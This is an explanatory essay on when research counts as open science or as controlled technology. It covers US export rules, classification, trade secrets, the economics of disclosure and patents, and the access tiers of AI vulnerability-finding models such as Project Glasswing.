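# Open and Controlled Publication: When Research Counts as Science and When It Counts as Technology

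## What does it mean to call research open or controlled?

In open science, anyone may have the results, and the researchers may publish them without another party's permission. Controlled technology is technical information that its holder may release to some people only with a licence or permission, usually from a government. Subject matter alone does not determine whether research is open or controlled, and the same finding can be treated as either. Physicists, cryptographers, virologists and, most recently, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have all had to work out where a particular result belongs. The hard cases mostly involve dual-use research, which can serve both beneficial and harmful ends.

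### One method, released four ways

A method for finding flaws in software might analyze a program's code and list the places where an attacker could break in. The same list can help a defender repair the program or an attacker get inside. The method fits into a few pages of text and some code, which stay the same in all four cases that follow.

A university group might write the method up as a journal paper. Under the US export rules in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technical information counts as "published" once the public can obtain it, for example from a library or an open website, with no restriction on sharing it further. Tools of roughly this kind circulate openly. RAPTOR is an open-source framework that directs AI models through security research. The security firm Forescout extended it and used it to find four previously unknown flaws in OpenNDS, a widely deployed program.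 One of them was in code that Forescout's researchers had already analysed by hand, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research*.

A company might instead keep the method as a trade secret. *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lists three conditions that information must meet to qualify under US law. Others who could profit from the information must not generally know it or be able to find it out easily by proper means. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. And it must have economic value because it is secret. A major limit of this protection is that a rival who works out the same method independently is free to use it.

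A government laboratory might put the method in a classified report. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows officials to classify only information that the US government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it, and only if they can identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. Eligible subjects include weaknesses in systems that bear on national security. The level depends on the expected harm: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

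Finally, a security team might send the method as a file to defenders it has vetted. Such teams often mark files with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that show who may read them. In *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Definitions and Usage*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, red limits a file to the participants in an exchange, amber to their organisations and those organisations' clients, and green to a wider community, while "clear" sets no limit. A stricter form of amber excludes the clients. *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, the version from FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, explains that ordinary amber includes clients so that they can protect themselves. Anyone who wants to share a file more widely than its label allows must get the sender's explicit permission.

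If a leak makes the method common knowledge, the company no longer has a trade secret. But the government's report stays classified until an authorized official declassifies it, even if someone posts it on a public website. A government employee can therefore be barred from discussing a report that anyone can read online.

### Audience and veto

Two questions separate the four cases. For whom is the result meant? And who can delay, alter or veto its release?

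| Form of the method | Intended audience | Who can delay, alter or veto release |
|---|---|---|
| Journal paper | Everyone | Nobody beyond the authors (a journal can reject the paper, but the authors can post it elsewhere) |
| Company secret | The company's own staff | The company |
| Classified report | People with a clearance and a need to know | Government officials |
| File for vetted defenders | The group named on the label | The sender |

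Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, make finer distinctions. They separate a release's content, timing and distribution, then ask when and by what process to use each option, who should take part in the decision, and who should manage and pay for it all. Their "distribution" corresponds to the question of audience. The question of veto covers who takes part in the decision and most of their discussion of timing, because the power to delay a result is a weak form of the power to stop it.

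Both questions are needed because the answer to one doesn't determine the answer to the other. A scientist employed by the US military can write a paper for the whole world and still need clearance before anyone outside sees it. A government can also get early access to work without having the power to block its release. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to set up a voluntary arrangement under which AI developers give the government access to their most advanced models 30 days before releasing them to any other organisation. Nothing in the order may be used to make such clearance mandatory, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). An earlier draft set the period at 90 days. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, argued that the shorter period lets companies comply without delaying a release.

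Whether company-funded university research counts as open can depend on whether the contract lets the company delay publication or refuse it. The company may read the manuscript first to protect its patent rights, and the work still counts as "fundamental research", the US export-law category for research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. If the company will also consider whether to withhold the results, the work loses that status, as University of California's *Identify and Safeguard Controlled Information* explains to its staff.

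### Peer review and pre-release review

Scientists are used to having others read their work before it appears, which makes it easy to run together two quite different kinds of reading. Peer review is a check on whether the work is sound. NeurIPS, a large annual AI conference, asks its reviewers whether a submission is technically sound and whether theory or experiment supports its claims. Pre-release review is a check on whether the work may go out. It happens before a paper, a dataset or a model is released, and the reviewer can delay, change or stop the release. (US regulations call it "prepublication review", a name that does nothing to prevent the confusion.)

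The US Department of Defense has long reviewed its staff's writing before release. Its reviewers look for classified material, export-controlled material and details that could endanger operations. They do not assess whether a paper is correct. Staff must submit research papers, theses, speeches and even novels on military subjects, but a cookery book is exempt if it has no connection with the author's work for the department. The duty to submit lasts for life, and the department sets no deadline for its answer. Companies also review research before release. Google stated in 2019, in a passage that Whittlestone and Ovadya reproduce, that it reviews the potential for abuse before making research available.

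Researchers whose paper fails peer review at NeurIPS can revise it, try another conference, or put it online the same afternoon, but a military scientist whose paper fails the department's pre-release review has nowhere else to take it. The two reviews can also conflict. Working examples of the flaw-finding method would convince a peer reviewer, but they would also worry an official deciding whether the paper may be released.

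Whether a manuscript goes first to the Department of Defense or to a journal can matter. The Department counts showing protected information to a single unauthorised person as public disclosure, and it advises authors not to give a publisher a copy until the Department's review is complete. Under the export rules, however, an unclassified manuscript counts as published once its authors send it to a journal's editors or reviewers, at home or abroad, intending it to be published if accepted.

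### Three reasons for secrecy

Commercial advantage is one reason to hold the flaw-finding method back. Its owner can sell it, or sell the results, for as long as competitors lack it. (Economists have built a theory of the difference between science and technology on this motive.)

Another reason to control research is to prevent misuse. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave some 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the programme was extended to about 150 more in June. The company said it limited access to give defenders a head start on attackers. OpenAI gave the same reason for restricting its own model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, but opened it to many more users, with thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams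 in its access scheme. According to The Standard's *OpenAI announces restricted-access cybersecurity model*, OpenAI said it did not think it practical or appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

The remaining reason is state security, which means preventing harm to a country. Under Executive Order 13526, officials may not classify information to conceal violations of law, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. They also may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security.

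No comparable list binds a company that cites misuse. In 2019, Whittlestone and Ovadya called for established processes so that laboratories could not use misuse "as an excuse" for keeping advances to themselves. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is restricting access to prevent misuse or for commercial gain. Project Glasswing included $100 million in usage credits for participants and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, according to the software developer and blogger Willison, which looks like an effort to get flaws repaired. But the model also had a price, $25 per million units of text in and $125 per million out, and restricting access to a product in high demand can also be good for business. A company can have both motives, and state security can be a further reason for restricting access. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security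 teams* reports that by October 2026 Anthropic was vetting the members of its least restricted access tier together with the US government.

When secrecy can end depends on the reason for it. Commercial reasons weaken when competitors catch up, and concerns about misuse weaken when defenders have repaired the flaws or attackers already have the same tool. An official who classifies a document must set a date or event for its release, normally within ten years but sometimes up to 25.

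### What an AI project can release

When the flaw-finding method is itself an AI model, "publishing the method" can mean at least five things.

- A paper tells readers how the developers built the system and how well it performed.
- Data lets recipients examine what the model learned from and train other models on the same material.
- Code lets them read and run the procedures for training or operating a model, provided they can supply whatever else those procedures need.
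- Model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves, let them run the model on their own computers and modify it.
- Hosted access lets them send requests to a model on the developer's servers and receive its answers, without ever holding the weights.

Each of these can be released without the others. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, the 2024 proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, describes an approach that starts by distinguishing access to training data from access to source code. Companies often publish a technical paper and a "model card", a short description of a model and its data, but these are typically not enough to replicate the model, according to *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025). A developer could therefore publish a full account of its flaw-finding model without releasing the part that finds flaws.

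For this reason, several writers have replaced "open" and "closed" with a scale. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, described six levels, from fully closed systems through staged release and two kinds of online access to downloadable and fully open systems. At every level, she saw a trade-off between preventing the concentration of power and limiting risk. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) examines the open end in more detail and ties the benefits and risks to which combination of components a developer makes public.

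The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives examples of different levels of access to AI models. The image generator Midjourney v7 is available only through a particular application. Programmers can build Claude 4 into their own software, and with GPT-5 they can also adjust the model for their own needs. Anyone can download the weights of Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. BLOOM, from the BigScience research project, comes with weights, data and code, but under a licence that restricts some uses.

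A developer can end hosted access at any time, for one customer or for all of them, but it cannot end access to weights once other people have copied them.

### What depends on the label

The label affects, to begin with, who may work on a project. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, tells its scientists that research loses its exclusion from export control if they accept a sponsor's or government's approval over publication, or limits on the citizenship of the team. The University of California forbids its employees to agree to restrictions on publication or on foreign participants at all, even verbally. Where the work is controlled technology, showing it to a foreign colleague in the next office can count as a "deemed export", that is, an export to the colleague's country. (The legal tests are intricate, and they do not turn on nationality alone.)

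The label also determines whether a release needs a licence, and in June 2026 both consequences reached AI. On 12 June, ten days after the executive order with its voluntary 30 days, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving its Mythos or Fable models to any "foreign person" wherever located, according to a copy of the letter described in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The requirement applied to a product the public could already use, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company said it could not shut out only foreign users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* reports that a further letter on 26 June exempted those employees and certain trusted partners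 for one of the models, Mythos 5. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Miller (2026), *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Whether US law gave the department this power over hosted access is disputed.

The label also limits who can check a result. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. It reported that the model had helped to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that 588 of these flaws were previously unknown. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* noted that independent verification was limited. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, did some checking and classified 81 of the flaws that OpenAI's researchers found in Firefox as high severity.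 A maintainer can confirm a flaw in its own software without seeing the model that found it. But a researcher would have to run the model to learn how many false alarms it raised, or whether a cheaper one would have done as well, and running it requires OpenAI's approval.

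## Is disclosure what separates science from technology?

The economists Dasgupta and David (1985), in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, asked whether there is a valid economic distinction between scientific and technological research. They concluded that there is, and that it shows in how urgently each community discloses its findings. Scientists rush to publish new results, while technologists withhold theirs at least until they have earned something from them. The economist Azoulay (2024) was still teaching the contrast in a course on innovation nearly four decades later.

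In this argument, "technology" is broader than "controlled technology". It includes anything its holder keeps back for gain, whether or not a government requires a licence.

### Four criteria that fail

People usually distinguish science from technology by how general, abstract or practical the knowledge is, or by who paid for it. Dasgupta and David found all four criteria deficient. *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge* (Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 1996), a later restatement with more history, shows the reasons most clearly.

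If disclosure is what separates science from technology, the logicians of medieval India were technologists, even though few subjects are more abstract than logic. They tended not to share their work. No religious order supported them, so they lived off landowning patrons and pupils, and important systems of logic mostly died with the scholars who knew them. Practical research can likewise count as science, since government agricultural stations work on thoroughly practical problems and publish what they find. The source of funding doesn't separate science from technology, because taxes pay both for those stations and for military laboratories that keep their results secret. Generality doesn't either, because a company can publish a list of the flaws in one program while keeping secret a more general technique for finding flaws in any program.

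Even if the counterexamples were rare, and scientists did on the whole produce more general knowledge than technologists or take bigger risks with their time, someone would still have to explain why. Barba Navaretti and colleagues look for the explanation in the institutions that pay for research, and treat any difference in the knowledge itself as a consequence of those institutions.

### What each community expects of its members

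Researchers who join the scientific community take on an obligation to disclose their final discoveries completely and quickly, and to let other members inspect them. In the technological community, they are instead obliged not to reveal their findings fully to the public, and possibly not even to fellow technologists.

The sociologist Robert Merton described the scientific side of this distinction in 1942. Under his norm of communal ownership, a discovery belongs to the whole community, and the discoverer keeps only the credit for it. In *The Economic Logic of "Open Science"*, David (2003) connects this norm with another of Merton's, scepticism. Scientists are supposed to test one another's claims, and they can't test a result whose method is secret. David adds that individual scientists often fall short of these norms, including some who profess them in public.

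Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, drew a similar contrast from publishing habits. He held that scientists want to write papers, while technologists avoid writing them but are glad to read other people's. Barba Navaretti and colleagues repeat a version of the aphorism ("scientists only write, engineers only read") and admit that it exaggerates. Price went further than the economists and claimed that scientific knowledge is "basically different" from all other forms of creative activity, because it is universal, positive and impersonal (Price 1974). But he added that the philosophical truth of these qualities mattered less than the fact that scientists generally act as if science had them, so his distinction still rests largely on how scientists behave.

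Defining science as research that people disclose risks circularity, because it makes it true by definition that scientists disclose their work. Barba Navaretti and colleagues concede that the contrast in conduct "describes without explaining", and they explain it by a difference in goals. As institutions, science aims to increase the stock of knowledge, while technology aims at rents, meaning the income that someone can earn from knowledge because others lack it or may not use it.

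Disclosure serves the first goal in two ways. It lets people with the right equipment or imagination use a finding in ways its discoverer could not, and it lets peers catch mistakes before others build on them. A company seeking rents needs these benefits less. If a process works and makes money, it matters little whether rivals have checked the theory behind it, and every rival who learns of the process takes a share of the profit.

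### How the priority rule pays for publication

A scientist who publishes a finding can no longer sell it, so why would anyone work hard to discover things and then give them away?

Knowledge is hard to sell because buyers need to know what an idea is before paying for it, and once they know, they no longer need to buy it. Kenneth Arrow, whose 1962 paper founded the modern economics of invention, thought this difficulty was worst for fundamental research, because its uses may lie in fields the seller has never heard of. Charging for knowledge that already exists is also wasteful. One person's use leaves no less for others, so a price that deters people from using it deprives them of the benefit without saving any resources. Governments and universities therefore pay researchers directly and let everyone use the results.

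A patron who pays researchers directly can easily check whether they come to the laboratory, but not how hard they think, and failure may mean either laziness or bad luck. If universities paid for effort, scientists could slack and claim to have worked hard. They could also enter a scientific race just to collect the payment for entering. So the reward has to depend on results, which peers can judge if the scientist discloses them.

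Rewarding the runner-up is also difficult, because once the winner has published, a loser can copy the result and claim to have reached it independently. A second paper reporting the same result also adds little, unlike a second ton of coal, which, as David points out, is worth about as much as the first. Science therefore follows the priority rule, which gives nearly all the credit to whoever makes the discovery first. The rewards include promotion, grants, prizes, the esteem of colleagues and sometimes a law or effect named after the discoverer.

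A pure winner-takes-all contest would leave the losers without an income. They couldn't easily borrow against a future discovery, because a lender can't see their effort any better than a patron can. Universities solve the problem by paying a fixed salary, usually for teaching, with the rewards for priority on top. Arrow called the fit between teaching and research "something of a lucky accident" for the economy.

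A scientist acquires a kind of property in a finding by giving up exclusive possession of it. Self-interest therefore gives scientists a reason to follow Merton's norm of sharing findings, at least once the work is finished. But if a scientist reveals a promising partial result, a rival may complete it, so scientists often keep unfinished work secret until they are sure of the credit. Secrecy is thus part of ordinary academic life, although it normally ends when a paper is published.

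Barba Navaretti and colleagues give several reasons for a society to keep both institutions. The best is probably variety, since nobody knows in advance which lines of research will succeed, and teams competing under one set of rewards tend to choose projects that are too similar. Dasgupta and David (1994), in *Toward a new economics of science*, add that each institution is poorly suited to the other's purpose. The rules of open science suit the long-run growth of knowledge, though they don't allocate research effort perfectly, and they are quite unsuitable for extracting the most income from existing knowledge. The rules of technology don't ensure that open science gets enough money. *The Republic of Open Science* (David, 2014) describes the two as complementary systems, each of which can raise the other's productivity if governments keep them in balance.

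### Why patents fit neither side

A patent gives an inventor a temporary right to exclude others from using an invention, in exchange for a public description of it. Dasgupta and David called the status of patents "ambiguous". Like the priority rule, the patent system rewards disclosure and rewards whoever comes first. But the reward is a property right that restricts others' use of the disclosed knowledge, and its value depends on what the market will pay.

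Patents don't always protect what they disclose, either. Rivals can read the description and look for another way to make the same product. They may not need the description, since just knowing that a problem has a solution is valuable.

Bell Laboratories faced this trouble with the transistor, which its researchers discovered in late December 1947. By one later estimate, about twenty-five organisations could have made a transistor once they knew it was possible. Two of the inventors, John Bardeen and William Brattain, had an interest in publishing quickly to secure their scientific priority. The laboratory wanted to understand the device better first, so that it could file good patent applications. It filed the first in February 1948 and kept the discovery secret for about seven months, until just before the inventors' paper appeared in the *Physical Review*. Judged by disclosure, the researchers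 went from being technologists in the spring to being scientists by the summer, although their discovery was the same.

### An invented decision

Bell's seven-month delay was an embargo, a finite period between a result and its publication. Simple arithmetic with invented figures shows why a company might choose an embargo over both immediate publication and permanent secrecy.

A company has a method that its rivals lack, and its lead is worth 10 million a month. The rivals would find the method in nine months on their own, or six months after a paper on it appeared. Once they have the method, the company gains nothing by keeping it secret.

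| When the company publishes | When rivals have the method | Lead lost through publication | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Month 6 | 3 months | 30 million |
| After 3 months | Month 9 | None | Nothing |
| After 6 months | Month 9 | None | Nothing |
| Never | Month 9 | None | Nothing |

If the company publishes in month *t*, rivals have the method in month 9 or month *t* + 6, whichever comes sooner. Publishing before month 3 costs 10 million for each month early.

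Because no company knows its rivals' timetable, it may have reason to choose a six-month embargo even if three months looks sufficient. (Google DeepMind reportedly delays some of its AI papers by six months.) Suppose unaided rivals are equally likely to need six months or twelve, so the average is still nine. Immediate publication costs nothing if the rivals are fast and 60 million if they are slow, or 30 million on average. With a three-month embargo, the average cost is 15 million, because slow rivals still arrive in month nine instead of month twelve. A six-month embargo eliminates the cost in both cases, but fast rivals would have the method on the day the embargo ended and could publish first and take the credit.

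Credit matters to the company because it matters to the people the company wants to hire. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern 2004) compared the job offers that the same young biologists had received from different employers, and found that firms that let their researchers publish offered roughly a fifth less money. A simple comparison of salaries might hide this discount, because better scientists may both earn more and end up at firms that publish. The discount is the net result of two effects: scientists accept lower pay because they like to publish, but a firm that does better research because it takes part in science may have more money to share with them. Stern's sample was small and came from one field, so the same discount may not hold for AI researchers today.

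Still, the figure gives a sense of scale. If the invented company forbade publication, it might have to pay its researchers 30 million a year. If it allowed publication and paid a fifth less, it would save 6 million a year. Publishing one such method immediately would use up five years of savings. With a six-month embargo, the company would still save 6 million if its researchers didn't mind the wait, and 3 million if they valued a delayed paper half as much as a prompt one. Either is better than permanent secrecy, which saves nothing on salaries.

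For this company, immediate publication makes sense only if delay would cost more than 30 million in lost credit, recruits and reputation, which is a lot to expect from one paper. But most findings are worth much less than 10 million a month. When the lead is worth 100,000 a month, immediate publication costs 300,000, and being first could easily be worth more. The same company, with the same staff and the same interest in science, would then publish some results at once, delay others and perhaps never publish a few. Communities that disclose and communities that don't would therefore differ in how much they publish, how soon, and how much money they give up to do so.

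### Research that is basic and useful

The political scientist Donald Stokes, in *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), objected to placing research on a line from basic to applied. He classified it by two separate criteria, whether it seeks fundamental understanding and whether the researchers have a use in mind. Niels Bohr's work on the structure of the atom meets only the first, and Thomas Edison's inventions meet only the second. Louis Pasteur's studies of microbes meet both, and Stokes called such work use-inspired basic research.

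Pasteur's research was both fundamental and practical, which counts against the criteria that Dasgupta and David rejected. It doesn't directly undermine their own criterion, because the answers to Stokes's two questions don't determine whether a researcher will publish. Pasteur published a great deal and also took out patents on brewing beer. But research like his does make the criterion harder to apply. Research that promises both understanding and income attracts both kinds of patron, and the researcher may belong to both communities and have different obligations to each.

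### One finding, patented and published

Biologists who make a patentable discovery often both publish and patent it. Fiona Murray, who studies the economics of innovation, traced discoveries in tissue engineering that appeared in both a scientific paper and a patent, and researchers now commonly study such patent-paper pairs. A well-known example is Harvard's OncoMouse, a mouse engineered to develop cancer. The researchers described it in *Cell* in 1984, and Harvard received a US patent on it in 1988. Universities had gained more reason to do both in 1980, when the Bayh-Dole Act allowed them to patent the results of publicly funded research.

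Patent-paper pairs are hard to fit into any theory that sorts findings into science and technology. They fit more easily into a theory that sorts conduct, because the paper brings credit under the rules of science and the patent brings rents under the rules of technology. *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge* (Gans, Murray and Stern, 2013) models a firm and a scientist who bargain over what to disclose, with four possible outcomes: secrecy, a patent alone, a paper alone, or a pair. The scientist wants to publish, but publication can weaken the firm's competitive position. A patent eases this conflict by protecting some of what the paper discloses, so in the model stronger patent rights can lead firms to publish more.

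That result is theoretical, and it concerns whether the firm publishes. Whether other researchers then use a patented finding less is a separate, empirical question. Still, the result counts against treating patents only as a form of closure, because a patent may allow a firm to publish a finding it would otherwise keep as a trade secret.

### What the paper leaves out

Dasgupta and David's theory works best for codified knowledge, which people can write down and pass on easily. But much of what researchers know is tacit. They learn it by doing and by watching others, and they may be unable to put it into words.

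The sociologist Harry Collins, in *The TEA Set* (1974), followed laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of gas laser, the TEA laser. Although plans and papers were available, Collins found no laboratory that had built a working laser from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with someone at a laboratory that already had one, and advice from a go-between who had never built the device was not enough. Personal contact also let scientists choose what to disclose, and some answered visitors' questions truthfully but left out things the visitors hadn't known to ask about.

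So a finding can be public, in that anyone may read about it, and still be unusable for most readers. *Contracting for Technological Information* makes the related point that new information can be extremely costly for firms to adopt, largely because they must change procedures and train staff.

In the invented example, tacit knowledge makes publication cheaper. If the paper leaves out so much that rivals need eight months to reproduce the method, immediate publication costs the company one month's lead, or 10 million instead of 30 million. The company could collect most of the credit and keep most of the advantage. Patent-holders sometimes do something similar. Barba Navaretti and colleagues note that a patent may serve mainly to advertise that its owner has a trade secret for sale, since the research behind the invention also produced know-how that the patent doesn't contain. But even an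 incomplete paper can give away much of the advantage when, as with the transistor, hearing that something works is most of what a competent rival needs.

How much of what they know researchers write down depends partly on how they are rewarded. Turning a skill into instructions that a stranger can follow takes effort, and credit for a paper is one reason to make that effort. The institutions therefore also help determine which knowledge is codified and which stays tacit, so this distinction can't serve as an independent test of what is science.

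### Why firms publish

Many companies have published a great deal of research, so technology is not simply the realm of secrecy. Nathan Rosenberg asked in 1990 why firms pay for basic research. Part of his answer was that a firm needs its own researchers to understand and use what outsiders discover. In-house research works like an admission ticket to a network of scientists. People who never contribute to such a network tend to learn less from it, so on this view a company may publish to learn from other scientists.

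The best large-scale evidence comes from *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (2021), by Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Lia Sheer. They examined some 800,000 corporate publications from 1980 to 2015 and used patent citations to identify whose inventions drew on them. Firms produced more research when their own inventions used it, and less when their rivals' inventions did. The invented company would behave in roughly the same way. The finding also suggests that firms can become less open because rivals have become better at using what they publish, even if the science hasn't changed. Earlier work by Arora and other co-authors had found that large firms' publishing declined over the decades after 1980, while they continued to patent.

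None of this overturns Dasgupta and David's account, which describes the rules of two communities without claiming that every member always obeys them. The 1996 restatement calls its own contrast a caricature. The rules are still a good guide to what people do by default. Unless they have a reason to do otherwise, a university physicist will release a finding and a company engineer will withhold it. But the rules are a poor guide to what the finding is about. The difference between the two communities is also more a matter of degree than the original contrast allows, since companies publish, universities patent, and academic scientists withhold partial results.

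The theory is weakest where the motive for secrecy isn't money. Barba Navaretti and colleagues place military laboratories in Technology because they keep secrets, but the theory explains secrecy as a way to earn rents, which these laboratories aren't trying to do. David's 2003 paper is more careful and lists defence research separately from commercial research. The theory has the same problem when someone withholds a finding to prevent its misuse. An official who classifies a weapons result has no monthly income from keeping it secret to weigh against the value of a paper, and the scientist who produced it can't accept a lower salary in return for permission to publish.

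## When does export law treat research as controlled technology?

US export law sorts research much as Dasgupta and David did, by whether researchers disclose it, even though governments wrote export law for state security, the motive their theory explains least well. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the Commerce Department's rules on goods, software and technology with civil and military uses. Under the EAR, a laboratory's results are usually not controlled if the researchers are free to publish them. The subject of the results matters mainly when the researchers are not free to publish. European law gives more weight to the purpose of the research, so a project can be free of control in the United States and need a licence in the Netherlands.

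### The Corson report

In the early 1980s, US officials feared that the Soviet Union was arming itself with the help of American research, and some wanted tighter control of open channels, including universities. The Department of Defense and the National Science Foundation (NSF) sponsored a study chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The study produced the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), usually known as the Corson report.

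Corson's panel found that a great deal of US technology had reached the Soviet Union, much of it directly relevant to weapons, but that very little had come from universities or open scientific communication. The panel called this a "strong consensus". Its briefers included the deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency, so it did not hear only from professors with an interest in keeping research open. It was more concerned about the know-how that visitors gain from long periods of work on US research projects. It also doubted that controls could protect information for long, because the Soviet Union had many other ways to get it, some outside US jurisdiction. The panel thought controls would slow American science and hamper the training of researchers, and it preferred "security by accomplishment" to "security by secrecy".

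It recommended no restrictions on any university research, basic or applied, unless the technology met all of these conditions:

- It is developing rapidly, and little time passes between the basic science and its application.
- It has direct military uses, or it is dual-use and concerns methods of production.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
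- The United States is the only source, or the other possible sources are friendly countries that guard it equally well.

The last condition is easy to overlook. If an ally's laboratories would publish the same result next month, a US restriction burdens American researchers while keeping almost nothing from the Soviet Union.

The National Academies panel thought the government should consider classifying research that met all four conditions and would demonstrably lead to military products in a short time. That left a small "gray area", such as campus work on integrated circuits that merged directly into manufacturing methods. For this work, the panel accepted written agreements with at most two kinds of restriction. An agency could bar nationals of designated countries from taking part in the project. It could also ask for certain manuscripts when researchers sent them to a publisher, and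 then had 60 days to seek changes but could not order them.

The panel did not want officials to use export regulations for these gray areas. Researchers found the regulations vague and hard to understand, and the government's guidance was not much better. Its list of militarily critical technologies ran to about 700 pages, and part of it was classified, so some exporters couldn't read it.

### The 1985 directive

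President Reagan turned much of this into policy on 21 September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly. The definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production, because companies and governments ordinarily restrict the results.

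The directive keeps the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible" and relies on classification where national security requires control. Each agency must decide whether to classify the work before it awards a grant or contract, so scientists have a fair chance of knowing at the outset whether their results will be secret. The agency must also review its awards periodically. The directive has no equivalent of Corson's gray area. Unclassified fundamental research is unrestricted, except that agencies may restrict it "as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

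That exception is large because export-control laws are statutes. Academics greeted the directive with relief, but *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that the directive and the memorandum sent to the Cabinet with it contained a loophole. The directive also covers only federally funded research at colleges, universities and laboratories. So a scientist who wants to know whether she may show her results to a foreign colleague also needs to check the export regulations, which adopted the directive's definition almost word for word.

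### What remains of the directive

The directive is still in force. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, reaffirmed it in 2001, and *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities*, an article by lawyers published on Mondaq in early 2026, calls it "still-current". The article also says that concern about China is putting pressure on the directive's premise that open university research is an advantage for the United States.

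The pressure has mostly come through conditions on funding. In the defence authorization act for fiscal 2025, Congress barred the Department of Defense from funding fundamental research that universities conduct with institutions on a list the department keeps, or with those institutions' employees. It extended the bar to 2026. Mondaq's *The Pentagon Gives 30 Universities Two Weeks To Audit And Report* (2026) reports that the list held 130 institutions by August, most of them in China and the rest in Russia and Iran, and that a July expansion had added prominent civilian universities. On 17 August the department told 30 universities to audit their foreign collaborations and report by the end of the month. The American Council on Education objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. In a release reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Announces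 Research Security Mitigation Results From Academic Institutions*, the department counted more than 80 "termination-related actions" across the 30 universities. Some of these actions ended relationships with organisations not on the list.

NSF, which funds much of the country's academic science, announced a similar ban in a letter of 8 July 2026. Mondaq's *New NSF Policy On Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026) explains that the ban would cover research with organisations on several government lists or with their employees, and that NSF intended to introduce it in the fiscal year that began on 1 October. Quaggin's *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (2026) reports that NSF had previously decided such cases one by one. A bill before Congress would apply the Defense Department's rule to all federal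 research funding.

These measures restrict whom a scientist may work with before publication, but none of them stops anyone from publishing. The Defense Department's ban is consistent with the 1985 directive because Congress enacted the ban and the directive makes an exception for statutes. NSF's ban is harder to reconcile with the directive, which protects the "conduct" of unclassified fundamental research as well as its reporting, so a ban announced by letter would need a statute to authorize it.

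### The questions in order

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers the EAR, sets out the test in *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. The order of the test's questions matters because a favourable answer to an early one usually makes the later ones unnecessary.

The first step is to decide whether the information is "technology", which the EAR define as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, or to install, maintain or repair it. Information outside that definition is generally not subject to the regulations. For example, a measurement of the distance to a star doesn't help anyone build anything, so the astronomer can skip the rest of the test. The inventor of a heat-resistant alloy has to continue, because the recipe is technology. The remaining steps apply to software as well as technology.

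Information is also free of control if it counts as published under section 734.7. This covers information posted openly or submitted to a journal, as well as drafts that authors intend to publish and send to co-authors, conference organisers or researchers doing fundamental research. Authors can therefore share a draft with such colleagues abroad before submitting it to a journal. Information in open patents and anything a university teaches in a course listed in its catalogue are free of control too.

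Whether export law controls unpublished information depends on whether it arises from fundamental research and whether the researchers intend to publish it. Section 734.8 uses the 1985 definition of fundamental research, adds mathematics, and requires that the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national-security reasons. The current wording comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). Applied research qualifies, as does research in a company's laboratory if the company lets its scientists publish.

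Under export law, researchers "intend to publish" their results to the extent that they are free to publish them without restriction, even if they have no draft or target journal. A notebook of failed experiments that nobody will ever write up can therefore qualify if its owner was free to put it online.

Information that fails all these tests is "subject to the EAR", but it needs a licence only in some cases, depending on whether the technology is on the Commerce Control List, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it. Unlisted technology usually needs no licence, except for certain destinations, recipients and uses.

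People often miss two limits on the exclusion for fundamental research. It covers information and software but not physical items, so a laboratory that posts a paper online still has to check the rules before it ships the prototype. It also covers the results of research but not the controlled information used to produce them. If an engine manufacturer lends a university its controlled design data for an open project, the data remain controlled and the university must restrict access to them, even though the students can share their findings freely.

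### Which reviews are harmless

Many contracts let someone read a manuscript before it goes out. Such pre-release review leaves the results outside the EAR in the following cases.

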